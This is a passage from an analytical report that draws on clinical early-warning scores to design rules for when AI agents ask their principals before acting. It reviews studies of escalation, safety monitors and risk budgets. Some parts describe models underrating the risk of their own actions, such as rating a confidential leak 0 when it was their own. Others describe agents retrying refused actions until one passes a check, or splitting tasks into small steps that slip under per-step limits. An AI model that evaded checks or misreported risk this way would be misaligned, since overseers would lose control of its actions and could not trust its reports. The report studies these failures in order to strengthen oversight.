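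Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at a stated accuracy of about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. By the fitted trend, two other models would escalate more than half the time even at a stated accuracy of 100%. Model size didn't predict which models escalated more.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly, overestimating it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% because its errors, which ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, largely cancelled out.

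DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct this behaviour in two of the models. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower penalty when the penalty for an error was four times that for asking.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

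Further training on worked examples that multiplied the error rate by the cost did better still. Qwen3.5-9B then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which was not in its training.

This result is less impressive because the prompt gave the model the probability it needed. The model had learned to apply the formula, but not to recognize when it was likely to be wrong. Without the probability, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that wrong number. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted four times as much as asking.

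The tasks were also much simpler than most agents' work. Each had two possible answers, actions had no consequences, and nobody answered the escalated questions. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, so their individual thresholds matter less than the finding that a model's caution has to be measured before anyone relies on it.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model proposes several next actions and scores each for how likely it is to be what the user wants. Because these scores can be unreliable, the designers use example instructions with known correct actions to set a cut-off that the correct action will pass with a probability the user has chosen, such as 90%. If exactly one action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it seeks help. The guarantee depends on statistical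 assumptions, chiefly that new instructions resemble the examples.

### Updating the estimate during a task

An agent's chance of success can change as it works. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a small language model keeps a running estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and hands the task to a larger model when the estimate falls too low. The helper is another model, but the decision has the same form as deciding when to call a person.

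At each step, the small model produces a signal, such as how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next words. Comparing how common each signal is in labelled examples of successful and failed attempts gives a likelihood ratio. Each ratio multiplies the odds of success, as with vital signs. If the model starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5, a signal half as common in successes as in failures cuts the odds to 0.75, a chance of 43%. A second such signal lowers the chance to 27%.

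Shaikh also drops the assumption that the helper is always right. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below

helper's chance of success − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If the helper is always right, the threshold is the same as before. If asking carries a penalty of 1, an error carries a penalty of 20 and the helper is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 95% to 90%. Earlier in a task, it can be better to wait for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the best threshold was 2% to 8% for most of the task and jumped to 75% at the end.

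The method fails when the model is confidently wrong. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failing attempts the signals of successful ones. When 30% of failing attempts had these signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the small model needed more help.

Shaikh also ran a test with real models on 257 programming tasks, judged by automated tests of the code. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. Handing 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average less than a third of the way through, raised the success rate to 74.7%. A rule that waited for the small model to finish before deciding used over 40% more generated text to reach about 75%. This count weights text from both models equally, although the larger model costs more to run.

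The test used a simplified version of the method, with one fixed threshold and an estimate based on running averages. Its results support the idea that evidence gathered over a task can show when to hand over, but it involved only one pair of models and one kind of task. It also didn't include a rule that reacts to a single bad signal.

### The nearest comparisons

None of these papers tests a fixed trigger against a summed score on the same agent actions. Shaikh's simulation comes fairly close, comparing the running estimate with a rule that hands over as soon as any one signal passes a limit, each using its best limit. With a wrong answer counted as 1, the average total penalty was 0.151 for the running estimate and 0.161 for the single-signal rule. In two other versions of the simulation, including one with correlated signals, the running estimate's penalty was lower by 0.007 and 0.008.

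The simulation almost guaranteed that adding up the signals would do better than reacting to a single one, because every signal from a doomed attempt came from the same shifted distribution. If a doomed attempt had produced one terrible signal and 39 normal ones, the single-signal rule would probably have done better. The signals were also repeated measurements of one thing, whereas an agent might have separate reasons for consulting its principal.

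*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used real data, but from content moderation rather than agent actions. Language models judged whether texts and videos broke a policy, and the researchers tested rules for sending doubtful judgements to a human reviewer. One rule used a learned weighted sum of several signals, including the model's word probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. The other rules each used a single measure of uncertainty. The researchers checked the models' judgements against existing labels on the items.

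On the text items, the weighted sum was better than the best single measure at ranking correct judgements above wrong ones for all seven models tested. The AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for one model, but by less than 0.01 for two others. On the videos, the sum did better for three models and worse for six, slightly in some cases and clearly in others. Only 45 of the roughly 300 test videos had wrong judgements, so these differences are uncertain.

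The reported savings are less reliable than the rankings. For GPT-4o-mini on the text items, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 for the weighted sum, $132 for the best single measure and $127 for never asking a human. Their formula adds a cost for each missed error and subtracts the same amount for each one caught, which counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Counting it once gives, by this report's calculation, about $120 for the weighted sum and more than $200 for the single measure. The weighted sum still costs far less than the single measure, but only slightly less than never asking.

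This is because a human check cost about 64% as much as an error. By the threshold formula, asking was worthwhile only when the model was less than 36% sure of being right, but the rules in the study asked much more readily than that.

Even this study doesn't compare an "any one" rule with an "add them up" rule, because each rival rule used only one measure. Researchers could make that comparison with the same signals by giving each signal its own limit and setting the limits so that both rules send the same number of items to a person.

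## Which clinical lessons carry over to agents

Ward staff and AI agents face a similar decision about when to call for help, but that alone is a poor reason to copy the ward's rule. The hospital results depend on facts about illness and vital signs. A lesson carries over only if equivalent facts hold for an agent's actions, and some of them don't.

### When to add and when to set a limit

Adding up points works on a ward because the vital signs mostly reflect one underlying fact, whether the patient is deteriorating. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is whether the principal would object to the agent's next action. An unfamiliar supplier, a slightly high price and a vague instruction are each weak evidence that the principal would object.

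If the principal would object to 1% of an agent's actions, and each point on a risk score doubled the odds of an objection, five points would raise the chance of an objection to 24%. Jarvis and colleagues found a similar relationship between NEWS points and serious events, but nobody seems to have checked whether risk points for agents behave this way. Some points would also overlap, because a vague instruction makes it harder both to know what the principal wants and to tell whether an action departs from it.

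A single limit suits a harm that is serious enough by itself to justify a call for help. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, it hardly matters that the deletion cost no money. A clear instruction to delete it makes a mistake less likely but may not be enough. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's cost threshold, if losing the database is 10,000 times as bad as answering a question, the agent needs 99.99% confidence before it acts alone. An agent probably can't estimate its own reliability that precisely, so a fixed limit is simpler and safer.

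A patient keeps getting worse while a nurse waits for a doctor, but most agent actions can wait, and the principal can prevent the harm by saying no. A correct alarm is therefore often more useful to an agent's principal than to a ward, where the team may arrive and be unable to help. This is a reason to set lower thresholds for agents, except in urgent tasks or where the principal already gets too many requests.

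### Five factors scored from 0 to 3

A hypothetical agent that runs errands for a small business scores five factors before each action: money, irreversibility, people affected, departure from instructions, and doubt. The first three describe how bad a mistake would be, and the last two describe how likely one is. *AURA-Eval* treats the safety of an action as depending on who or what it affects, its consequences, and whether anyone can still intervene, which the first three factors roughly cover. The bands below are invented.

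| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | under £50 | £50–499 | £500–4,999 | £5,000 or more |
| Irreversibility | easy to undo | takes some work to undo | only partly reversible | permanent |
| People affected, besides the principal | none | 1–9 | 10–99 | 100 or more |
| Departure from instructions | none | loosely covered | not covered | against an instruction |
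| Doubt about what is wanted | none | slight | two plausible meanings | no clear meaning |

The agent could ask the principal first if any factor scores 3, if the total is 5 or more, or if either is true.

| Action | Points | Total | "Any 3" | Total of 5 or more | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of an old database, as instructed | 3 for irreversibility | 3 | asks | goes ahead | asks |
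| Buy a £300 coffee machine when told to restock the kitchen | 1 for each factor | 5 | goes ahead | asks | asks |
| Pay the £8,000 rent, as instructed | 3 for money, 1 for irreversibility | 4 | asks | goes ahead | asks |
| Merge two customer lists when the instruction has two plausible meanings | 2 for irreversibility, 2 for doubt | 4 | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |

The total score hides the deletion, just as it hid patient A's breathing rate. A rule that calls for help when any single item scores 3 misses the coffee machine, as the MET criteria missed patient B.

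However, these two misses aren't equally serious. Patient B could die even though no single reading looks alarming, because vital signs are symptoms of an underlying danger. Money and irreversibility are part of the danger itself. An action that scores 1 on all five factors can't do much damage if it is done only once, while a permanent loss may do great harm. The main clinical argument for adding up points is therefore weaker for factors that measure an agent's potential harm directly, and stronger for factors like doubt, which are only signs that something may be wrong.

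The request about the rent is unnecessary. The principal could prevent it by approving regular payments in advance, which is better than raising the spending limit for everything.

None of the three rules triggers a call for help about the customer lists, although the agent may well be about to do the wrong thing and could only partly undo it. Lowering the threshold for the total to 4 would catch this case, but the agent would then also ask about the rent. Doubt matters more when an action is hard to reverse, and neither adding the scores nor looking for a single 3 accounts for that.

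Unlike a nurse, an agent can also change the action so that it scores lower. If it backs up the database first, the irreversibility score falls from 3 to 0 and the agent no longer needs to ask.

### What extra triggers cost the principal

Suppose each factor scores 0 for 80% of actions, 1 for 14%, 2 for 5% and 3 for 1%, independently of the others. These frequencies are invented too, though the last has some support for irreversibility. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents using its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. The rules would then produce these requests:

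| Rule for asking first | Requests per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 26 |
| Total of 5 or more, or a 3 for irreversibility | 33 |
| Any 3 | 49 |
| Total of 5 or more, or any 3 | 60 |

Adding an "any 3" trigger to the total-score rule more than doubles the principal's load, whereas in Portsmouth it raised calls by 40%. Limiting the extra trigger to irreversibility adds only 7 requests per 1,000 actions and still catches the deletion.

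Even that limit may be too easy to reach. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and few principals want to approve every email. A developer could reserve the single limit for the permanent loss of something important, just as Jarvis and colleagues suggest stricter single-sign limits on a ward.

Graded responses reduce the load further, because the agent doesn't have to choose between silence and interruption.

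| Score | Response | Actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 0–2 | Log the action and carry on | 817 |
| Total of 3–4, with no 3 | Carry on and notify the principal | 122 |
| Total of 5–8, or any 3 | Ask first | 60 |
| Total of 9 or more | Stop the whole task | about 0.1 |

Stopping the whole task makes sense at a very high total because the agent may have misunderstood the whole job, not just one step. A notification is useful mainly when the principal can still reverse the action, so it would help little with the customer lists. Sending 122 separate notifications would be a nuisance, so a daily summary is probably better.

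Anthropic's records of its coding agent, Claude Code, suggest how people respond to frequent requests. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, so they hadn't simply stopped supervising it. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the hospital evidence on false alarms is consistent with it.

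### Where each design works best

Single limits work best for an agent with a few dangerous tools that its developer can list in advance. They can be set without outcome data, and they still work when some other factors are unknown. They also show the principal at once why the agent is asking, whereas with only a total score of 6, the principal would have to work out the problem. Fleming and colleagues recommend showing the reason for each escalation, such as a high-risk change to a firewall, so that reviewers can decide quickly and don't tire of alerts.

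A summed score works best when mistakes are minor and the evidence of a mistake is spread over several clues, as in customer service or routine shopping. Much of agents' work may fit this description. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Claude itself classified these reasons, so the percentages are rough.

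Using both rules suits a general-purpose agent, which may buy biscuits one minute and delete records the next. In the six-sign example, using both reduced accuracy only slightly when they shared one allowance of false alarms. In the five-factor example, keeping within that allowance means raising the threshold for the total, making the single limits harder to trigger, or both.

In any of these designs, the agent should also be allowed to ask for help at any score, as a worried nurse is. But its judgement that everything is fine shouldn't cancel a request the rule has triggered.

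### How engineers dealt with masking

Car makers also had a masking problem. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, how often its cause occurs and how hard it is to detect. For years they multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. This number is closely related to a summed score, because multiplying the ratings ranks failures in the same order as adding their logarithms.

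*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares a possibly fatal failure rated 10, 6 and 2 with a barely noticeable one rated 2, 6 and 10. Each has a priority number of 120, the product of its three ratings. Multiplying ratings can also hide a danger more than adding them does, because one low rating shrinks the whole product. A possibly fatal failure rated 10, 9 and 1 scores 90, below the cut-off of 100 that some firms have used.

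In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with tables of "action priority". The tables assign high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings, giving severity the most weight and detection the least. They give high priority to the failure rated 10, 6 and 2 and low priority to the one rated 2, 6 and 10. AIAG (2019) describes the method as based on the three ratings individually and in combination.

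However, the tables don't treat severity as a trigger by itself. Quality Digest (2020) points out that a failure that could kill someone gets low priority if its cause makes it physically impossible, even if nobody could detect it. Under the older approach, engineers had to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority number, a combination rule much like the one in NEWS. Well before 2019, the official manual (AIAG, 2008) also suggested that engineers not use the priority number as their main way of assessing risk.

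Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings to see how the two methods differ. A cut-off of 100 on the priority number would have required action on 5,141 of them. The tables gave high priority to 3,199 sets, and 249 of those (8%) had a priority number below 100. The tables also gave low priority to 625 sets with a number of 100 or more. Acting on both high and medium priorities would have required about as much work as the old cut-off.

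The simulation used random ratings and shows only where the two methods disagree, so it isn't evidence that the tables prevent more failures. The new handbook was also meant to help suppliers. *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2023), a white paper from VDA QMC, the German association's quality centre, explains that suppliers had been struggling with two different sets of rating tables.

Still, a table could fix the customer-list case. A developer could take the highest of the three harm scores and the higher of the two scores for a likely mistake, then choose a response for each of the 16 combinations. A 2 for harm with a 2 for doubt could mean "ask first", while a 3 for money with no doubt could mean "notify". The table could still require the agent to ask before deleting the database. A table that kept all five factors separate would have 1,024 entries, more than most developers would want to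 fill in.

### Points without outcome data

Early warning scores were supported by a great deal of data by the time NEWS appeared. In *ViEWS*, Prytherch, Smith and colleagues (2010) tested the score NEWS was based on using observations from 35,585 admissions, and the hospital knew which patients had died. Agent developers, including Pan and Hou, rarely have comparable data.

This may matter less for the points than for the threshold. Prytherch and colleagues designed ViEWS mainly from existing research and knowledge of physiology, and used the records to test it. ViEWS had an AUROC of 0.888 for death within 24 hours, and the 33 other scores they tested ranged from 0.803 to 0.850. So quite different points tables all ranked patients fairly well, as Dawes's work on crude weights would predict. A developer who gets the direction of each factor right might get a decent ranking without much data.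 But medicine had decades of research on what a fast pulse means, and there is no comparable research on what an agent's doubt means.

Without data, a developer can't know how often the principal would object at a total of 5, or how many requests that threshold would produce. The developer can at least count the requests easily by running the score silently for a week. Prytherch and colleagues built a tool for the same purpose, which compares the number of calls that different scores would trigger.

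A single limit needs less evidence than an aggregate score, because a developer already knows that losing a database is bad. A developer with no outcome data can reasonably start with a few strict limits and add an aggregate score later.

### Factors the agent rates itself

Nurses measure a pulse, but an agent may have to judge for itself how risky its action is. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models rate their own actions fairly. The researchers presented the same action either as something the model had just done or as material from a user in a fresh conversation. All ten models tested, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, showed the bias in at least some settings.

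In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated whether the fixes were correct. When they rated the fixes in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they wrote and rated a fix in the same response, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because they gave higher ratings to broken fixes, which are the most important ones for a warning rule to catch.

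Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Large changes in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably help.

Both kinds of rule can fail if the agent scores factors too low. If it gives irreversibility a 0 instead of a 3, the single limit no longer triggers a request, and the total also drops by 3 points. A smaller bias across all the factors harms the total more than the single limit. If the agent rates each factor of the coffee machine purchase one point too low, the total falls from 5 to 0. On a ward, errors in different vital signs partly cancel out, but a biased agent may get all five factors wrong in the same direction.

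The best remedy is to leave as little as possible to the agent's judgement. Ordinary software can read the price and count the recipients of an email. Fleming and colleagues assign each tool a risk score in advance, based on the tool's importance to the business, so the agent doesn't choose the score. A fixed score is crude, however, because the same delete command can remove a temporary file or the only copy of a database. Software could check for a backup before setting the irreversibility score.

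Rating departure and doubt still requires a judgement about meaning. A developer can ask a model for these ratings in a fresh conversation, without presenting the action as the model's own. In the study, telling a model that it wrote something produced little bias alone, so the layout of the conversation seems to be what matters. Khullar and colleagues also warn that testing a self-monitoring model on examples it didn't produce can make it look better than it is, so a developer needs to test the rater on the agent's own actions.

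A rule that triggers at a fixed score, such as 3, may be unsuitable even when ratings are unbiased, because it depends on their absolute values. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of agent actions from 1 to 10, and regards the scores as more meaningful for comparing actions than as absolute values.

Ratings can also be missing because the model that provides them is slow or unavailable. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a safeguard that sends an action for review if its judge can't be reached. Some nurses count a missing vital sign as 0, and this safeguard avoids doing the same with a missing rating.

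### Tasks split into small steps

An agent can easily divide a task into pieces that each look harmless, which a patient can't do with an illness. If an agent makes 120 purchases of £45, each scores 0 for money, but a single order for the same £5,400 would score 3. This can happen without anyone intending it, because agents already work in small steps, and training that rewards them for finishing without interruptions might favour smaller ones.

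According to *AgentTrust*, most safeguards in production check each call separately. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 multi-step agent runs for testing safety monitors, assumes that agent risks usually build up over several steps and seldom appear as one openly harmful response. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions also misses risks that build up this way, because its analysis couldn't link separate actions into sequences.

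It is better to add up the underlying amounts and then score the result than to add up the points from every step. If one step in 20 scores a harmless 1, adding points would bring a 200-step task to 10 with nothing wrong. It would also miss the 120 purchases, because each one scores zero. The agent would instead keep a running count of the money spent and the people affected, and compare the work so far with the original instruction. For irreversibility, scoring the worst single step may be enough. Money also needs a total for each principal over a day or a month, because otherwise the count restarts with every new task.

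*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives each workflow a risk budget. Before a step, the system estimates how much harm the step could do in a bad case and compares this with the remaining budget. If the step would use up the budget exactly, the agent may take it but then has to stop. If the step would exceed the budget, the agent picks a different action and tries again.

Trying again after a refusal favours actions whose risk the estimate understates. If the check wrongly passes 5% of dangerous actions, an agent that tries ten different ones has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. After one or two refusals, it would be safer for the agent to ask the principal.

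*DreamGuard* (2026) scores the immediate danger of an action separately from the risk that has built up over the task. It can allow, hold or block the action, and it holds the action when risk has built up. This is a combination system with a graded response, applied over time.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the step scores into one score for the run and sets the threshold to keep risk below a level the user chooses. It also includes a proof that checking only the final answer doesn't control the risk of the whole run. An agent could, for example, produce a correct sales report after copying customer data somewhere it shouldn't. But a score at the end comes too late to prevent actions with lasting effects, so the agent also needs a check before each step.

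### Testing the rules on logged decisions

A developer could use an agent's own log to compare "any 3", a total, and the two combined. For each action, the log would need to record the five factors as they stood before the agent acted, with both the points and the raw values, such as the price.

The harder part is finding out when the agent should have asked. Unlike DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's data, an agent's log seldom records what a person would have decided. The principal, or someone who knows what the principal wants, would have to review past actions and make that judgment without seeing the scores or, ideally, the outcomes. The sample should include actions the agent took without asking, because past requests alone can't show what the old rule missed.

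It is easier in one respect to judge whether a call for help was useful with agents than in the hospital studies. A principal who stopped an agent's action can say afterwards that it was a bad idea, but hospital records don't show the cardiac arrests that a team prevented.

The three rules must then produce the same number of requests, as in a fair hospital trial. With the frequencies assumed above, a total of 5 would trigger 26 requests per 1,000 actions. To match that, "any 3" would need stricter limits, which each factor would reach on only about 0.5% of actions, half as often as before. The combination would need both a higher total and stricter limits. The raw values are useful here because a scale of 0 to 3 is too coarse for such adjustments. Repeating the comparison at several request rates would give an efficiency curve like the one Jarvis and colleagues drew for NEWS.

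To compare two rules that trigger the same number of requests, the principal only has to judge the actions on which they disagree, because both rules catch the same mistakes among the rest. With the original thresholds, "any 3" and the total would disagree on about 46 of every 1,000 actions. The principal would still need to judge a random sample of the other actions to estimate how many mistakes both rules miss.

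Several precautions from the hospital studies apply to agents. Actions within a task are related, so a developer could repeatedly draw one action per task at random, as the Portsmouth researchers did with hospital stays. Counting the bad tasks in which the agent asked for help in time at least once is also useful. The developer should set the limits on older tasks and test them on newer ones, and should give a missed deletion more weight than a missed coffee machine purchase.

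If a model supplies any of the scores, the same action may get a different result each time it is scored. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, runs its test cases repeatedly through the classifier that decides whether to allow an action. If the classifier allows a case six times and blocks it four times, Cursor's engineers usually find that the policy or the prompt was too vague. An agent developer could run the same test on actions that score close to a threshold.

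The log is least informative about rare disasters. If 10,000 actions include no catastrophic one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The developer can add invented cases, such as a deletion with no backup, to check that the rule triggers a request, but these can't show how often such cases occur. A limit on permanent harm may therefore be worth keeping even if it seems to add only needless requests in the test.
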